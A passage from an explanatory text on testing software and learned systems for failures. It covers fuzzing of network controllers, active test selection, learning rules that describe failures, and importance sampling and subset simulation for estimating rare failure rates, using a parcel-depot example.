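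For each message, FuzzSDN finds field values that satisfy the chosen rule and then changes about one other field at random. Without these extra changes, the rules from the first round would determine which fields ever vary, and FuzzSDN could miss failures that depend on other fields.

Early rules are often wrong. In an example from Ollando and colleagues, the second round produces 115 new failures instead of the planned 190. This brings the total to 125 failures in 400 tests, so the third round aims for 175. After six rounds, 600 of the 1,200 test messages have caused failures.

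FuzzSDN was tested on two widely used controllers, ONOS and RYU. On ONOS, which copes well with altered messages, FuzzSDN caused 3,425 failures on average in four days. BEADS, an earlier tool that keeps to the message format but does not learn from its results, caused 270. Another tool, DELTA, caused 3, because the controller rejected most of its messages as malformed. Rules learned from FuzzSDN's tests had 99.8% precision and 75.5% recall, compared with 20.9% and 29.9% for rules learned from BEADS's. The evaluation messages also came from fuzzing, so precision would probably be lower on normal traffic, where failures are much rarer.

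RYU fails so easily that passes were the rare outcome for BEADS. FuzzSDN, which aimed for half of its tests to pass, caused fewer failures but produced better rules, with a recall of 96.7% against 70.7% for BEADS. The gain probably comes from having more real examples of the rare outcome, not from the equal split itself.

Choosing tests this way takes almost no time compared with running them. For a round of 200 messages on ONOS, the planning, message changes and learning together took about nine seconds, while restarting the controller and the simulated network 200 times took nearly three hours.

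### Likely failures, uncertain inputs or the boundary

Suppose the depot's tester fits a Gaussian process to the graded scores from the simulator, where a score below zero is a failure. It gives these predictions for three untested settings:

| Setting | Predicted score | Standard deviation | Chance of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, close to a known failure | −0.30 | 0.05 | almost 100% |
| B, far from every earlier test | 0.40 | 0.35 | 13% |
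| C, between a known failure and a known pass | 0.02 | 0.08 | 40% |

A tester runs A to get another failure. To explore, the tester runs B, because its score is the most uncertain. To find exactly where failures begin, the tester runs C, because it is closest to the boundary between passes and failures. C's outcome, pass or fail, is also the most uncertain, so people whose predictors give only a probability of failure often call choosing tests like C uncertainty sampling, even though B's score is far less certain.

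Some rules combine these considerations. The straddle rule, which Betti, Chatzi and Tiso (2026), in *Efficient regime boundary detection in discontinuous simulation models*, use as a benchmark, selects the input with the highest value of

1.96*σ* − |*μ* − *h*|.

Here *h* is zero, and the values are −0.20 for A, 0.29 for B and 0.14 for C. The rule therefore selects B first, then settings like C as the large uncertainties shrink.

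Repeatedly running the setting most likely to fail produces many nearly identical failures. Parashar, Luo and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems*, searching real road scenes for ones in which a vision system detects vehicles badly. When they looked only for likely failures, 32% of tests failed, and the failures had a spread of 0.48, based on the average distance between them. When they looked only for unfamiliar scenes, 11% failed, with a spread of 0.91. Their full method picks unfamiliar scenes, keeps the ones likely to fail, then spaces out the tests within each batch. It produced failures in 24% of tests, with a spread of 0.78. It also found severe failures most often, though still in only 3% of tests, compared with 1% when they looked only for likely failures.

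Such a search can even find fewer failures in total. On a robot-grasping task where each test gave only success or failure, a version of the method without exploration did about as well as random sampling, because it relied on whatever failures happened to be in the first few tests.

**Uncertain inputs.** If the tester keeps the Gaussian process's settings fixed, *σ* depends only on where the earlier tests were, not on their results. Always choosing the input with the largest *σ* then amounts to spacing tests evenly, which can at best halve the average number of tests needed to find the first failure. With many parameters, the most uncertain inputs also tend to lie at the edges of the allowed ranges, where several parameters take extreme values at once. Tests concentrate there, and many of them may have little to do with real use.

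Testers who choose inputs with a predicted failure probability near 50% can run into a different problem. If the system behaves randomly, like the simulated humanoid, that probability may be correct. In that case, more tests won't move it away from 50%, so the tester may keep choosing inputs from the same region.

A predictor's boundary surrounds only the failures found so far. If the predictor confidently predicts passes everywhere else, a tester who stays near the boundary will never reach a second failure region. Tests can also bunch up along a single boundary. Betti and colleagues tried to trace a wavy boundary by always testing the candidates closest to the current estimate. This missed whole stretches of the curve, leaving larger gaps between the true and estimated boundaries than evenly spread tests chosen without looking at any results. On a wavier boundary, the evenly spread tests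 did better than every guided method in the early stages.

Their own method moves sideways along the estimated boundary and picks well-spaced points from it. It traced the wavy boundaries more accurately, but they acknowledge that there is no obvious reason it would discover a separate region.

Tests near the boundary also tend to find mild failures. Parashar and colleagues tested a four-legged robot with their own method and an earlier one that concentrated its tests near the failure threshold. About 20% of the tests chosen by their method produced the most severe failures, while the earlier method found none of these. The comparison used only 30 tests per method and two repetitions.

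*Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* compares all three ways of choosing tests on an artificial system with two parameters and two separate square failure regions. Each strategy used 90 tests, and the results are averages over five runs. The last column gives the error in the estimated failure rate as a share of the true rate, which is a rough check on whether the strategy mapped both regions.

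| Strategy | Tests that failed | Error in failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| uncertain inputs only | 4% | 4% |
| boundary only | 41% | 94% |
| likely failures only | 71% | 22% |
| a third of the tests for each | 30% | 4% |

The mixed strategy found about seven times as many failures as exploration alone, with a similar error. Exploration may look better here than it would with more parameters, since 90 tests can cover a two-parameter space fairly well but would cover very little of a six-parameter space. In 999 simulated tests of a neural network that detects runways from the air, the mixed strategy found 571 failures, while random tests would have found about six.

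The best mixture changes during testing. In *Balancing the exploration-exploitation trade-off in active learning for surrogate model-based reliability analysis*, Moran and Morato (2025) recommend exploring first, because there may be several failure regions, and then moving gradually to the boundary. They also try a version that explores more while the estimated failure rate is still fluctuating. On a range of standard engineering problems, these adaptive strategies reached every accuracy target within the budget, while the common fixed rules did well on some problems and badly on others.

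### Batches and sudden jumps

When a tester runs 50 simulations at a time, many of the 50 highest-scoring settings will be near-duplicates. With a Gaussian process, *σ* doesn't depend on results, so the tester can avoid this by choosing one setting, reducing *σ* around it as though the test had already been run, and then choosing the next. The tester can also group the promising settings into 50 clusters and run one from each. In the road-scene experiment, leaving out this kind of clustering reduced the spread of failures from 0.78 to 0.58.

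Gaussian processes usually assume that the score changes smoothly. At the depot, the score may drop suddenly when part of the label leaves the picture, and a smooth curve fitted through that drop will put the boundary in the wrong place. Betti and colleagues used a model of a genetic switch that settles into one of two very different states. No run guided by a Gaussian process reached an F1 of 0.95 within 250 tests. Predictors trained directly on which state the switch ended in did much better. When the score jumps suddenly, it can therefore be better to discard the graded score and learn only from passes and failures.

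Gaussian processes also become less useful as the number of parameters grows. They suit the four settings of the depot's simulator, but probably not the 1,000 numbers that an image network extracts from each photograph.

### Keeping a share of random tests

Every method above, including those that explore, relies on a model to choose new tests. If a Gaussian process assumes that scores change slowly when they change fast, *σ* will be small in places where the model is badly wrong, and exploration will skip them. Random tests can still land in those places because they don't depend on the model.

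Suppose the depot's tester has 1,000 new simulator tests and draws 200 of them uniformly at random. If an undiscovered failure region fills 1% of the simulator's space, the chance that at least one of the 200 lands in it is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or 87%. For a region that fills 0.1%, the chance is 18%. If 30% of the targeted tests fail, setting aside 200 tests gives up about 60 failures, most of them probably similar to failures the tester already has. That is a reasonable trade early on, when the model has little training data. Later, the tester might reduce the random share but should not drop it altogether.

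Marking which tests were chosen at random also helps. The tester can then predict their outcomes before adding them to the training data, and so check the predictor on inputs that were chosen without using its predictions.

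## Learning rules that describe failures and setting aside invalid ones

If a search finds 200 failures, the depot's developers have to look through 200 photographs, even though many of the failures may have the same cause. A rule such as "the model fails when the label tilts by more than 60 degrees and the lamps are below 30% brightness" is more useful. Operators can keep the lamps bright, and developers can test a repair on new inputs that fit the rule. A learning program needs inputs the model handles correctly, as well as failures, to find the limits of 60 degrees and 30%.

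Jodat and colleagues learn rules of this kind for systems with numeric inputs. Other systems fail after particular sequences of events. *Automata Models for Effective Bug Pattern Description* (Yaacov, Weiss and colleagues, 2025) describes these failures with automata, which are diagrams of states and the events that lead from one to the next.

The number of failures found can also overstate how good a test method is, because near-duplicate failures raise the count but do little to improve the rules. *Advancing Cyber-Physical Systems Testing with Machine Learning* (Jodat, 2026), a doctoral thesis that includes the 2023 study, reports that the group's method found 2.3 times as many failures as its competitors, but that its rules were only 2% to 14% more accurate.

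### Failures caused by the test

Some failures are spurious, meaning that an invalid or unrealistic input caused them. For example, Jodat and colleagues tested a simulated aircraft autopilot that should reach a chosen altitude within 500 seconds in calm air. It fails if the test holds the nose at least 28 degrees down and the throttle at or below a tenth of its maximum for the first 300 seconds. Under the aircraft's handbook, pilots should set enough throttle and not point the nose down when climbing, so this failure reveals no fault in the autopilot.

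Another example is a traffic shaper, a program on an internet router that divides the connection's bandwidth among eight classes of traffic so that video calls don't freeze. Every connection has a limit, and traffic above it will make the calls break up however good the program is. According to the learned rule, this limit is 75% of the combined maximum for classes 5, 6 and 7. Each test takes about four and a half minutes, so a tester who doesn't know the limit can waste days overloading the network.

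### The initial tests

The method needs an allowed range for each input and a graded score, where zero or above is a pass. It uses half of its initial budget for adaptive random tests. SMOTE then generates more inputs labeled with the rarer outcome. Jodat and colleagues discard SMOTE's labels and run every generated input to get its real score. In their experiments, most of these inputs had the rarer outcome.

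With an initial budget of 400, for example, the first 200 tests might give 160 passes and 40 failures. SMOTE then generates 120 inputs to make up the difference, and the remaining 80 tests are random. If failures filled only 0.2% of the space, the first 200 tests would have a 67% chance of containing none, and SMOTE would have no failures to interpolate between.

### When to skip a test

A surrogate now predicts the scores of new random inputs, so that the tester can skip some of the runs. The program trains it on 80% of the tests already run and measures its average error, *e*, on the other 20%. If *s* is the predicted score for a new input, then

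accept as a pass if *s* − *e* ≥ 0; accept as a failure if *s* + *e* < 0; otherwise run the test.

If the surrogate's error is 2, a predicted score of 8 means the real score is plausibly between 6 and 10. All of these are passes, so the tester accepts the prediction. For a predicted score of −1, the real score could be between −3 and 1, which includes both passes and failures, so the tester runs the input. The program then adds the real score to the training data and retrains the surrogate. Accepted predictions go only to the rule learner, so the surrogate never trains on its own predictions.

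Because no single kind of surrogate is best for every system, Jodat and colleagues train seven, including neural networks, random forests and Gaussian processes, and use whichever currently has the lowest error.

They call the range from *s* − *e* to *s* + *e* a confidence interval, but *e* is only the average size of the errors. If the errors follow a normal distribution, about 42% of them exceed *e*. A predicted score of 8 would then give the wrong outcome less than once in 1,000 times, but a predicted score of 2.1, which the tester also accepts as a pass, would give the wrong outcome about one time in five. Doubling the margin would cut the risk for the least certain accepted predictions to about 5%, but would require more runs.

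To measure how often the accepted labels were wrong, Jodat and colleagues ran all the skipped tests for 12 requirements on systems that take less than a second per test. On average, 1.43% of the labels in the resulting data sets were wrong, compared with 1.99% when using only the most accurate kind of surrogate. For one requirement on a flight-control component, switching between surrogates produced 3,433 labelled tests, 10 of them wrong. Random forests alone produced 3,500 with about 70 wrong, and support vector regression alone produced only 1,045 with 6 wrong. Repeating this experiment on the traffic shaper would have taken over a year.

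An error rate of 1.43% is low for these systems, but at the depot it would mean about 72 wrong labels among 5,000 parcels, which is far too many when there are only 10 real failures.

### From results to rules

When the budget runs out, the program converts every score to a pass or a failure and gives the results to RIPPER, a rule learner. RIPPER builds each rule by adding one condition at a time, then prunes conditions to avoid overfitting. Jodat and colleagues prefer it to a decision tree because the trees they tried produced 40% more rules and often repeated the same conditions in several branches. For the slow systems, the average rule had three or four conditions on two or three variables.

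The tester has to choose which quantities the rules can use. Jodat and colleagues left out the autopilot's target altitude because the autopilot should be able to reach any altitude in its range. For the traffic shaper, they also included sums of traffic across classes, since an overload depends on the total. They tried all 247 sums of two or more classes, as well as the eight classes separately, and kept the two choices that gave an accuracy above 80%. Without the right sum, the learner would have needed many rules to approximate a single limit on that sum.

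### Sampling near the boundary

The tester can also choose inputs close to the boundary between passes and failures and run every test, rather than using a surrogate to skip some. Jodat and colleagues compare two ways of choosing these inputs.

One method uses a regression tree, which splits the inputs into groups by thresholds and predicts the average score of each group. The program finds the two groups whose averages are closest to zero, one above and one below, and samples inputs within 5% of the thresholds that define them. In one example, three variables start with ranges of 0 to 20, 10 to 30 and 1 to 7. The tree's thresholds are 10, 20 and 5, so the new ranges are 9.5 to 10.5, 19 to 21 and 4.75 to 5.25.

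The new ranges cover only 1/2,400 of the original space. Later rounds can move a range but never widen it, so a tree that starts with the wrong boundary may keep the search away from the rest of the space.

The other way uses logistic regression, which draws a straight boundary. The program generates a few random inputs and runs the one closest to the line where the predicted chance of a pass equals the share of tests that have passed so far. If 70% have passed, it uses the line where the predicted chance is 70%. At the depot, it would use the 99.8% line, where nearly every test would pass, so this version would do little to concentrate tests on failures.

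Boundary sampling can also show where a small change in the input flips the outcome. Jodat uses regression trees to map such regions for the traffic shaper, and warns that their existence isn't a fault. Any connection goes from good to bad quality as traffic grows, so there must be a region in between, which applications should avoid.

### How accurate the rules were

The evaluation covers 16 requirements: one for the traffic shaper, three for the autopilot and 12 for faster flight-control components. Jodat and colleagues gave each method the same time, or an equivalent number of tests, and used half of that allowance for the initial tests. They then checked the learned rules on new random inputs.

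| Method | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| surrogates | 88% | 72% |
| boundary sampling, logistic regression | 87% | 62% |
| boundary sampling, regression tree | 85% | 64% |
| adaptive random testing | 83% | 57% |

The surrogate method's rules classified 83% of the inputs correctly. They were significantly more accurate than the rules from adaptive random testing on 14 of the 16 requirements, while rules from regression trees were significantly more accurate than those from adaptive random testing on nine, and rules from logistic regression on seven. Adaptive random testing stopped improving during the second half of the budget, while the other methods kept improving. The gain in precision is more valuable, because testers following a low-precision rule would avoid many inputs that the system handles well.

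Failures were not rare in most of this evaluation. The figures are averages over very different systems, but if the rules for a single system had 83% accuracy, 88% recall and 72% precision, about 37% of that system's random tests would fail. The rules would also flag about 20% of the tests that passed. With the same recall and false-alarm rate at the depot, where 0.2% of parcels fail, fewer than 1% of flagged parcels would be real failures. The ranking of the methods may still hold for rarer failures, but the study didn't test this.

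Jodat and colleagues also compared their method with Alhazen, an earlier tool that trains a decision tree, runs one new test for every path through it, retrains the tree and repeats. On the four slow requirements, trees trained on the surrogate method's data had 85% recall and 76% precision, against 83% and 73% for Alhazen. The surrogate method's trees were significantly more accurate on three of the four. These differences are small, and Alhazen was at a disadvantage because it was designed for structured inputs such as text files, and Jodat and colleagues had to adapt it to numbers.

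### Checking the rules

To look for spurious failures, Jodat and colleagues took the slow systems' rules that had no exceptions in the data and removed any that another rule implied. That left seven rules for the traffic shaper and 56 for the autopilot.

An engineer with more than 25 years of experience approved all seven traffic rules as descriptions of an overloaded network. Six had limits close to known thresholds. The engineer could not have predicted the rule about the sum of classes 5, 6 and 7. That rule led to a check of the source code, which showed that the program gives these classes priority over the others. Jodat and colleagues used the autopilot's handbook to confirm that 47 of its 56 rules described spurious failures, but they could not tell whether the other nine described real faults.

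The initial tests alone could have produced none of the 47 confirmed autopilot rules and only two of the seven traffic rules. The rest required the surrogate's extra tests, even though those tests raised average accuracy only modestly.

A rule with no exceptions in the test data can still be wrong for new inputs. If 30 independent tests match a rule and all of them fail, up to about 10% of matching inputs could still pass, at 95% confidence, by the same calculation as for a run without failures. The real uncertainty is greater, because the learner chose the rule to fit those tests and some of their labels may be the surrogate's predictions. The limits in a rule can also shift. In the 2026 thesis, a rule about the same three traffic classes has a limit of 68% instead of 75%.

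### What changes with learned models

The 2023 study by Jodat and colleagues tested only control and network systems, none of which was a trained model. They treated the systems as black boxes, looking only at their inputs and outputs. The flight-control benchmark they used includes a small neural network, but its specification was one of six they left out because the requirements either never failed or always failed.

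Because the method treats the system as a black box, it could run on a trained model without modification, provided that a few named numbers describe each input. The depot's simulator meets this condition with its four settings, but real photographs don't come with such numbers. A rule about the 1,000 numbers that an image network extracts would be unreadable, so someone would first have to label each photograph with properties such as wrapping and glare. The rules could then describe only failures that depend on those properties.

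The thesis compares the driving simulator's own conventional controller with Dave2, a neural network trained to turn camera images into steering commands. Both should keep a simulated car in its lane on the same kind of simple two-lane road. Jodat learned rules that predict a pass or a failure, or leave the test undecided. Rules from the method that did best overall predicted the correct outcome for 81% of tests of the conventional controller, but only 37% for Dave2. These figures are averages over several confidence levels and count undecided tests as wrong. The best method for Dave2 reached 48%.

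This comparison covers only one pair of systems, but one would expect this gap if a neural network's failures depend on details of the picture that road angle, weather and speed don't capture. Noise in the training results may also contribute. When Jodat ran each input ten times, 33% of Dave2's tests passed on some runs and failed on others, compared with 1.5% for the conventional controller.

Validity is also harder to define for pictures. In *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, Riccio and Tonella (2022) had 220 people and two automated validators judge inputs from five test generators for three classification tasks. The automated validators accepted 84% of the generated inputs, but the inputs did not always keep their expected label. At the depot, a generator might distort a 3 in a postcode until it becomes a clear 8. The picture is realistic, but a tester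 who still expects a 3 would record a failure when the model correctly reads an 8.

Many automated image validators reject pictures that are too unlike the training data. Unfamiliar inputs are one of the main reasons trained models fail in use, so it makes little sense to argue, as is usual, that a failure on such a picture reflects unfamiliarity and not a fault. If the training photographs contained few shiny parcels, a validator that rejects the most unusual 1% of pictures could remove the parcels that cause half of the depot's failures.

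### Skipping tests with learned rules

The thesis goes further than the 2023 study by using rules to decide which tests to skip. Rules that predict a failure are supposed to cover inputs that are invalid or outside the conditions the system was built for. Rules that predict a pass should cover inputs so easy that the tester would learn nothing from running them, such as a car driving slowly along the middle of a straight lane. The tester runs only the inputs for which the rules predict neither outcome.

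Jodat learns most of these rules by genetic programming, which repeatedly keeps the best candidate rules, then recombines and alters them. A formula that programmers use to locate faulty lines of code scores each candidate. It gives higher scores to conditions that match many failures and few passes, or the reverse for rules that predict a pass.

With rules of at least 90% confidence, the tester could skip 80% of the lane-keeping tests for the conventional controller and 30% of the tests for collisions with other cars in a simulated town. Fewer than 3% of all tests were failures that the rules predicted as passes. This is a good result for a system that fails often, but it would not be reassuring at the depot, where only 0.2% of parcels fail, because rules that missed every failure there would still stay under 3%.

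The rules were also fairly robust to an unreliable simulator. In the simulated town, between 21% and 79% of tests gave inconsistent results, depending on the requirement. Across the systems with inconsistent results, training on a different run of the same inputs changed the accuracy of the best method's rules by about 4 percentage points on average.

To see whether the rules made sense, Jodat had two graduate students compare 160 of them with technical standards, handbooks and published research. They judged that 80% agreed with the documents and 8.7% agreed in part. The documents did not cover the rest, but the students found all of those plausible. They found no rule that contradicted the documents. However, a language model selected the sentences that the students read, so they would have missed any contradiction in a sentence it left out.

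### Who may dismiss a failure

A system can be at fault for a failure even when documents explain it. One of the thesis's rules predicts a collision when a car enters a town at more than 90 km/h on a foggy night in dense traffic. The students marked the rule as agreeing with the documents because, according to published research, cameras and laser sensors work poorly in fog. But a good driving system would slow down in fog, and a tester who filtered out these cases would not learn that this system doesn't.

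A clearer case is the rule that Dave2 leaves its lane when the road turns by more than 15 degrees. Jodat treats this as an operating limit and suggests using the rule to warn the driver, which is sensible if the car is already in use. But if Dave2 is meant to drive on roads with such turns, these are ordinary failures and should count toward the failure rate.

Even the traffic shaper's limit is somewhat uncertain. The method learned it from this program's failures, so it applies to this design, and a better design might carry more. Testing a second traffic shaper on the same connection would help separate the connection's limits from the program's.

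The tester can safely dismiss a failure if its input cannot occur, such as a belt speed the motor cannot reach. If the input can occur but the requirements exclude it, the failure doesn't count against the main function, though the system may still need a safeguard. Jodat and colleagues point out that human error or a broken sensor can produce invalid inputs in real use. For instance, their nose-down rule could trigger a warning to the pilot, and the tester would then have to test that warning.

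The learning program cannot make this decision, because its data show when the system fails but don't show what users are entitled to expect. Developers shouldn't make it alone either, since every dismissed failure makes their system look better. At the depot, someone who knows which parcels arrive and what happens to those that go astray should make it, preferably using requirements written before the tests. Until that person decides, unexplained failures should count as real, as should failures under the nine undecided autopilot rules.

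The random reference sample can be used to check these decisions. A rule that dismisses certain labels as unrealistic is wrong if any of the 5,000 real parcels has such a label. If none does, up to 0.06% of parcels could still have such labels, by the 3/*n* rule. If the model fails on all of them, that is large enough to matter compared with a failure rate of 0.2%.

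## Estimating the failure rate from deliberately unrepresentative tests

After setting aside the invalid failures, the tester can use the real ones to estimate how often the system fails, correcting for how strongly the tests favoured each kind of input.

Suppose photographs taken in dim light make up 1% of the depot's traffic and account for 80% of its failures. The model then fails on 16% of dim photographs and about 0.04% of the others. A tester who runs 2,500 photographs of each kind can expect 400 failures from the dim ones and one from the rest. That is a failure rate of 8%, forty times the true rate. Weighting each group's rate by its share of real traffic gives the right answer:

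1% × 16% + 99% × 0.04% = 0.2%.

### Weighting each test

Statisticians call this a stratified estimate. Importance sampling makes the same correction test by test, so it also works when inputs don't divide into a few groups. Let *o*(*x*) be the probability of input *x* in real use and *q*(*x*) its probability under the proposal distribution. The importance weight is *w*(*x*) = *o*(*x*) / *q*(*x*). With an even split, a dim photograph has a weight of 1% / 50% = 0.02, and any other photograph has a weight of 99% / 50% = 1.98. The tester adds up the weights of the failed tests and divides by the total number of tests:

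estimate = (1/*n*) × Σ *w*(*x*ᵢ) × fail(*x*ᵢ),

where fail(*x*) is 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass. Here that is (400 × 0.02 + 1 × 1.98) / 5,000, or 0.2%.

To see why this works, take the average of one term over everything the proposal can draw:

Σ *q*(*x*) × (*o*(*x*) / *q*(*x*)) × fail(*x*) = Σ *o*(*x*) × fail(*x*) = *p*.

Since *q*(*x*) cancels, the estimate is right on average for any proposal that can generate every input that can occur and fail. The proposal may leave out inputs that always pass, because they add nothing to the sum. If it leaves out some failures, the estimate is too low on average by exactly the amount those failures contribute to the true failure rate.

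A tester who runs 5,000 dim photographs and no others will see about 800 failures and estimate the failure rate at 0.16%, which is a fifth too low. The 95% confidence interval, from 0.15% to 0.17%, is narrow but excludes the true rate, and the tester cannot detect the error from these results.

Calculating the weights also requires knowing the operating distribution. If 2% of real photographs are dim rather than the assumed 1%, the true failure rate is about 0.36%, and the standard error does not reflect this mistake. Counting dim photographs is much easier than counting failures, because a program can measure brightness without knowing whether the parcel reached the right chute.

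### How to divide the tests

The even split produces forty times as many failures as random testing, but the relative error falls only from 32% to 20%. For two groups with traffic shares *s*₁ and *s*₂, failure rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and *n*₁ and *n*₂ tests, the variance of the estimate is

*s*₁² × *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *s*₂² × *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂.

With the even split, ordinary photographs account for 97% of this variance. The tester expects only one failure among them, but each such failure raises the estimate by 0.04 percentage points, 99 times as much as a failure on a dim photograph. There is a 36% chance that no ordinary photographs fail, in which case the estimate would be about 0.16%, while two failures would make it about 0.24%.

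The variance is smallest when the number of tests in each group is proportional to *s*√(*p*(1 − *p*)), which is 0.0037 for dim photographs and 0.0199 for the others. About 16% of the tests should therefore use dim photographs.

| Dim tests | Other tests | Expected failures | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 50 (random sample) | about 4,950 | 10 | 32% |
| 778 | 4,222 | 126 | 17% |
| 2,500 | 2,500 | 401 | 20% |
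| 4,500 | 500 | 720 | 45% |

Running 90% of the tests on dim photographs produces 72 times as many failures as random testing but a worse estimate of the failure rate. Any share of dim photographs from 10% to 30% keeps the relative error below 18%, so the tester does not need to find the exact best split. To get the error much below 17% with 5,000 tests, the tester would need to know more about which of the ordinary photographs fail.

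### Avoiding very large weights

A proposal can cover every failure and still be almost useless. Suppose the tester runs 4,995 dim photographs and five others. There is a 99.8% chance that none of the five fails, in which case the estimate is about 0.16%. If one does fail, it adds 20 percentage points to the estimate. The estimates average out to the true rate of 0.2%, but any single estimate is either a fifth too low or far too high.

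The usual safeguard is a defensive mixture, in which the tester draws a share *α* of the tests from a targeted distribution and the rest from the operating distribution. Because every input keeps at least (1 − *α*) of its usual probability, no weight can exceed 1/(1 − *α*). *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) uses *α* = 0.15 for a simulated drone, which limits the weights to 1.18. At the depot, the same *α* would mean drawing 15% of the tests from dim photographs and 85% from ordinary traffic. About 16% of all the tests would then be dim photographs, which is almost exactly the best split.

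### The ideal proposal and the cross-entropy method

The best possible proposal would draw only failures, in proportion to how often each occurs in real use:

*q*\*(*x*) = *o*(*x*) × fail(*x*) / *p*.

At the depot, 80% of this proposal's tests would be dim failures and 20% other failures. Every weight would equal *p*, so a single test would give the exact failure rate. As Kinnear and DiazDelaO (2026) point out in *Niching Importance Sampling for Multi-modal Rare-event Simulation*, nobody can use this proposal directly because its formula contains the unknown *p*. But it shows that a practical proposal should aim to follow the real frequency of failures, and not concentrate on the most certain or most severe ones.

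Uesato and colleagues approximate *q*\* with a learned failure predictor. The *cross-entropy method* instead searches a family of simple distributions, such as normal distributions, for the member closest to *q*\*. It measures closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of ln(*q*\*(*x*)/*h*(*x*)) over inputs drawn from *q*\*, where *h* is the candidate distribution. Since the first tests may contain no failures, the method approaches *q*\* in stages.

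Suppose the light in the depot's simulator follows a normal distribution, and the model fails whenever a photograph is at least four standard deviations darker than average, or about once in 32,000 photographs. The tester runs 1,000 photographs from the operating distribution and treats the tenth with the worst graded scores as provisional failures. The next proposal is a normal distribution centred on their average darkness. The tester repeats this with each new batch, using importance weights to calculate the average, until at least a tenth of a batch are real failures. A last update then uses only those. If the spread stays fixed, the batches look like this:

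| Batch | Centre of the proposal, in standard deviations darker than average | Share of tests that fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.003% |
| 2 | 1.76 | 1.2% |
| 3 | 3.32 | 25% |
| 4 | 4.23 | 59% |

The fourth batch alone gives an estimate with a relative error of about 7%. Random testing would need about 7 million tests to reach the same error, compared with 4,000 here. This example is unusually easy because it has only one variable and one failure region.

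Basing each update on only the worst tenth of a batch of tests wastes the rest. *Safe Cross-Entropy-Based Importance Sampling for Rare Event Simulations* (Gao and Karniadakis, 2025) therefore builds on an improved version of the cross-entropy method that uses every test and gives more weight to those closer to failure.

### Multilevel splitting

*Multilevel splitting*, or subset simulation, divides one rare event into several common ones. If each event in a sequence can happen only when the one before it has happened, the probability of the last is a product:

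*p* = P(*F*₁) × P(*F*₂ given *F*₁) × … × P(failure given the event before it).

At the depot, *F*₁ could be a graded score below 0.7 and *F*₂ a score below 0.5, with failure at zero. *Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis* (Kanjilal and Bect, 2026) describes the standard procedure, in which the tester sets these thresholds from the test results instead of choosing them in advance.

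The tester runs 1,000 inputs from the operating distribution and sets the first threshold so that 100 of them score below it. Each of these 100 starts a Markov chain, a sequence in which the program makes each input by randomly changing the one before. The program accepts or rejects each change by a rule that keeps inputs in their real-life proportions, and it always rejects a change that raises the score above the threshold. Chains of ten inputs each give 1,000 inputs below the first threshold. The tester sets a second threshold so that a tenth of these score below it, and repeats the process until the threshold reaches zero.

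Splitting can estimate a failure rate of one in a million in six steps, each with a conditional probability of 0.1 and 1,000 samples. If the samples in each step were independent, the relative variance of a step would be (1 − 0.1) / (1,000 × 0.1), or 0.009. The total over six steps would be 0.054, which gives a relative error of √0.054, or about 23%. Splitting would need at most 6,000 tests for this precision, while random testing would need 1,000,000 / 0.054, or about 18.5 million.

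In practice the samples are not independent, because each input in a chain resembles the one before. Small changes leave the input almost the same, and large ones usually fail the threshold. When the program rejects a change, the chain repeats the old input. If 1,000 correlated samples are only as informative as 250 independent ones, the relative error doubles to 46%.

The loss can be large, as in one of Kanjilal and Bect's artificial systems, which has four equally important failure regions and fails 1.33 times in a million. With 4,000 independent samples at each step, the relative error would be about 9%, but over 10,000 runs it was 49%. Correlation between samples probably explains much of the difference, though uneven coverage of the four regions may have contributed. Even so, each run took about 36,000 tests, while random testing would need about 3 million for the same error.

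### Why these methods need a graded score

Both methods rank tests by a score that shows how close each one came to failing. With a failure rate of one in a million, a first batch of 1,000 depot tests would almost certainly all pass, so if the only results were pass or fail, the tester could not tell which 100 to keep. The score must also fall gradually as tests get closer to failure, because if it drops suddenly, ranking the earlier tests doesn't help.

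*SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to learn a score for systems that lack a good one. The researchers train a network to place passes and failures in different parts of an abstract space, then score a new input by its closeness to the failures. They tested this on a handwritten-digit classifier by adding random disturbances to 100 images. The true average failure rate was 0.403%. Five learned scores gave estimates of 0.402% to 0.403%, while subset simulation with a conventional score gave 0.96%. Wang and colleagues attribute this overestimate to a badly set threshold that counted too many inputs as failures.

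The comparison shows how much damage a poor score can do, but it doesn't show that splitting was worthwhile here. The learned scores used about 660,000 to 715,000 runs of the classifier. At a failure rate of 0.4%, that many random tests would produce over 2,600 failures and estimate the average rate to within about 2% of its value. The method also needs examples of failures to learn from, and random testing supplies plenty at 0.4% but hardly any at one in a million.

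### Missed failure regions

A search guided by scores can miss a failure region when there are several separate ones. Suppose the depot's score falls quickly as labels tilt and then levels off, but hardly changes as the light dims until it suddenly drops. Tilted labels will then fill the worst tenth of the first batch, even if dim light causes most real failures. The next batch starts from those tilted labels, so the search may never return to dimly lit ones.

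Kanjilal and Bect measured this on an artificial system with a large failure region and a smaller one that attracts the search. The true failure rate was 3.19 in 100,000. Over 10,000 runs of standard subset simulation with 500 samples per step, the average estimate was 3.23 in 100,000, but most runs gave far lower estimates and a few very high ones raised the average. The typical error, calculated on a logarithmic scale, was a factor of about 78.

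Their remedy is to divide the input space into sectors and give each its own threshold, so that a promising sector cannot crowd out the others. This reduced the typical error to a factor of about three, with only 6% more tests. When they drew the sectors so that one contained both the main region and part of the smaller region, the error was as large as before. The remedy therefore requires some idea of where the regions are. At the depot, the tester could use separate thresholds for tilted and dim labels, but this would not protect against a cause that nobody had thought of.

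Gao and Karniadakis reduce the need to guess. They add a *heavy-tailed* component to the proposal, which draws inputs far from the centre more often than normal or similar distributions do, and phase it out as the search narrows. They also start with 20 components and automatically remove the superfluous ones, because extra components often made the standard method worse. On a problem with three failure regions, the standard method with three components was off by 24% on average, and the heavy-tailed version was off by 8%.

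The heavy-tailed version did especially well on a problem with two opposite failure regions and a failure rate of about 8 in 100 billion. Its average was within 1% of the true rate, individual runs varied by 5.5%, and it took about four rounds of 1,000 tests. The standard version was off by 23% on average, varied by 32% and took more than six rounds. These problems had only two inputs. With many inputs, nearly all the probability lies in a thin shell around the centre, and heavy tails waste tests outside it. Gao and Karniadakis therefore thin the tails as the number of inputs grows, and say that heavy tails then bring little benefit.

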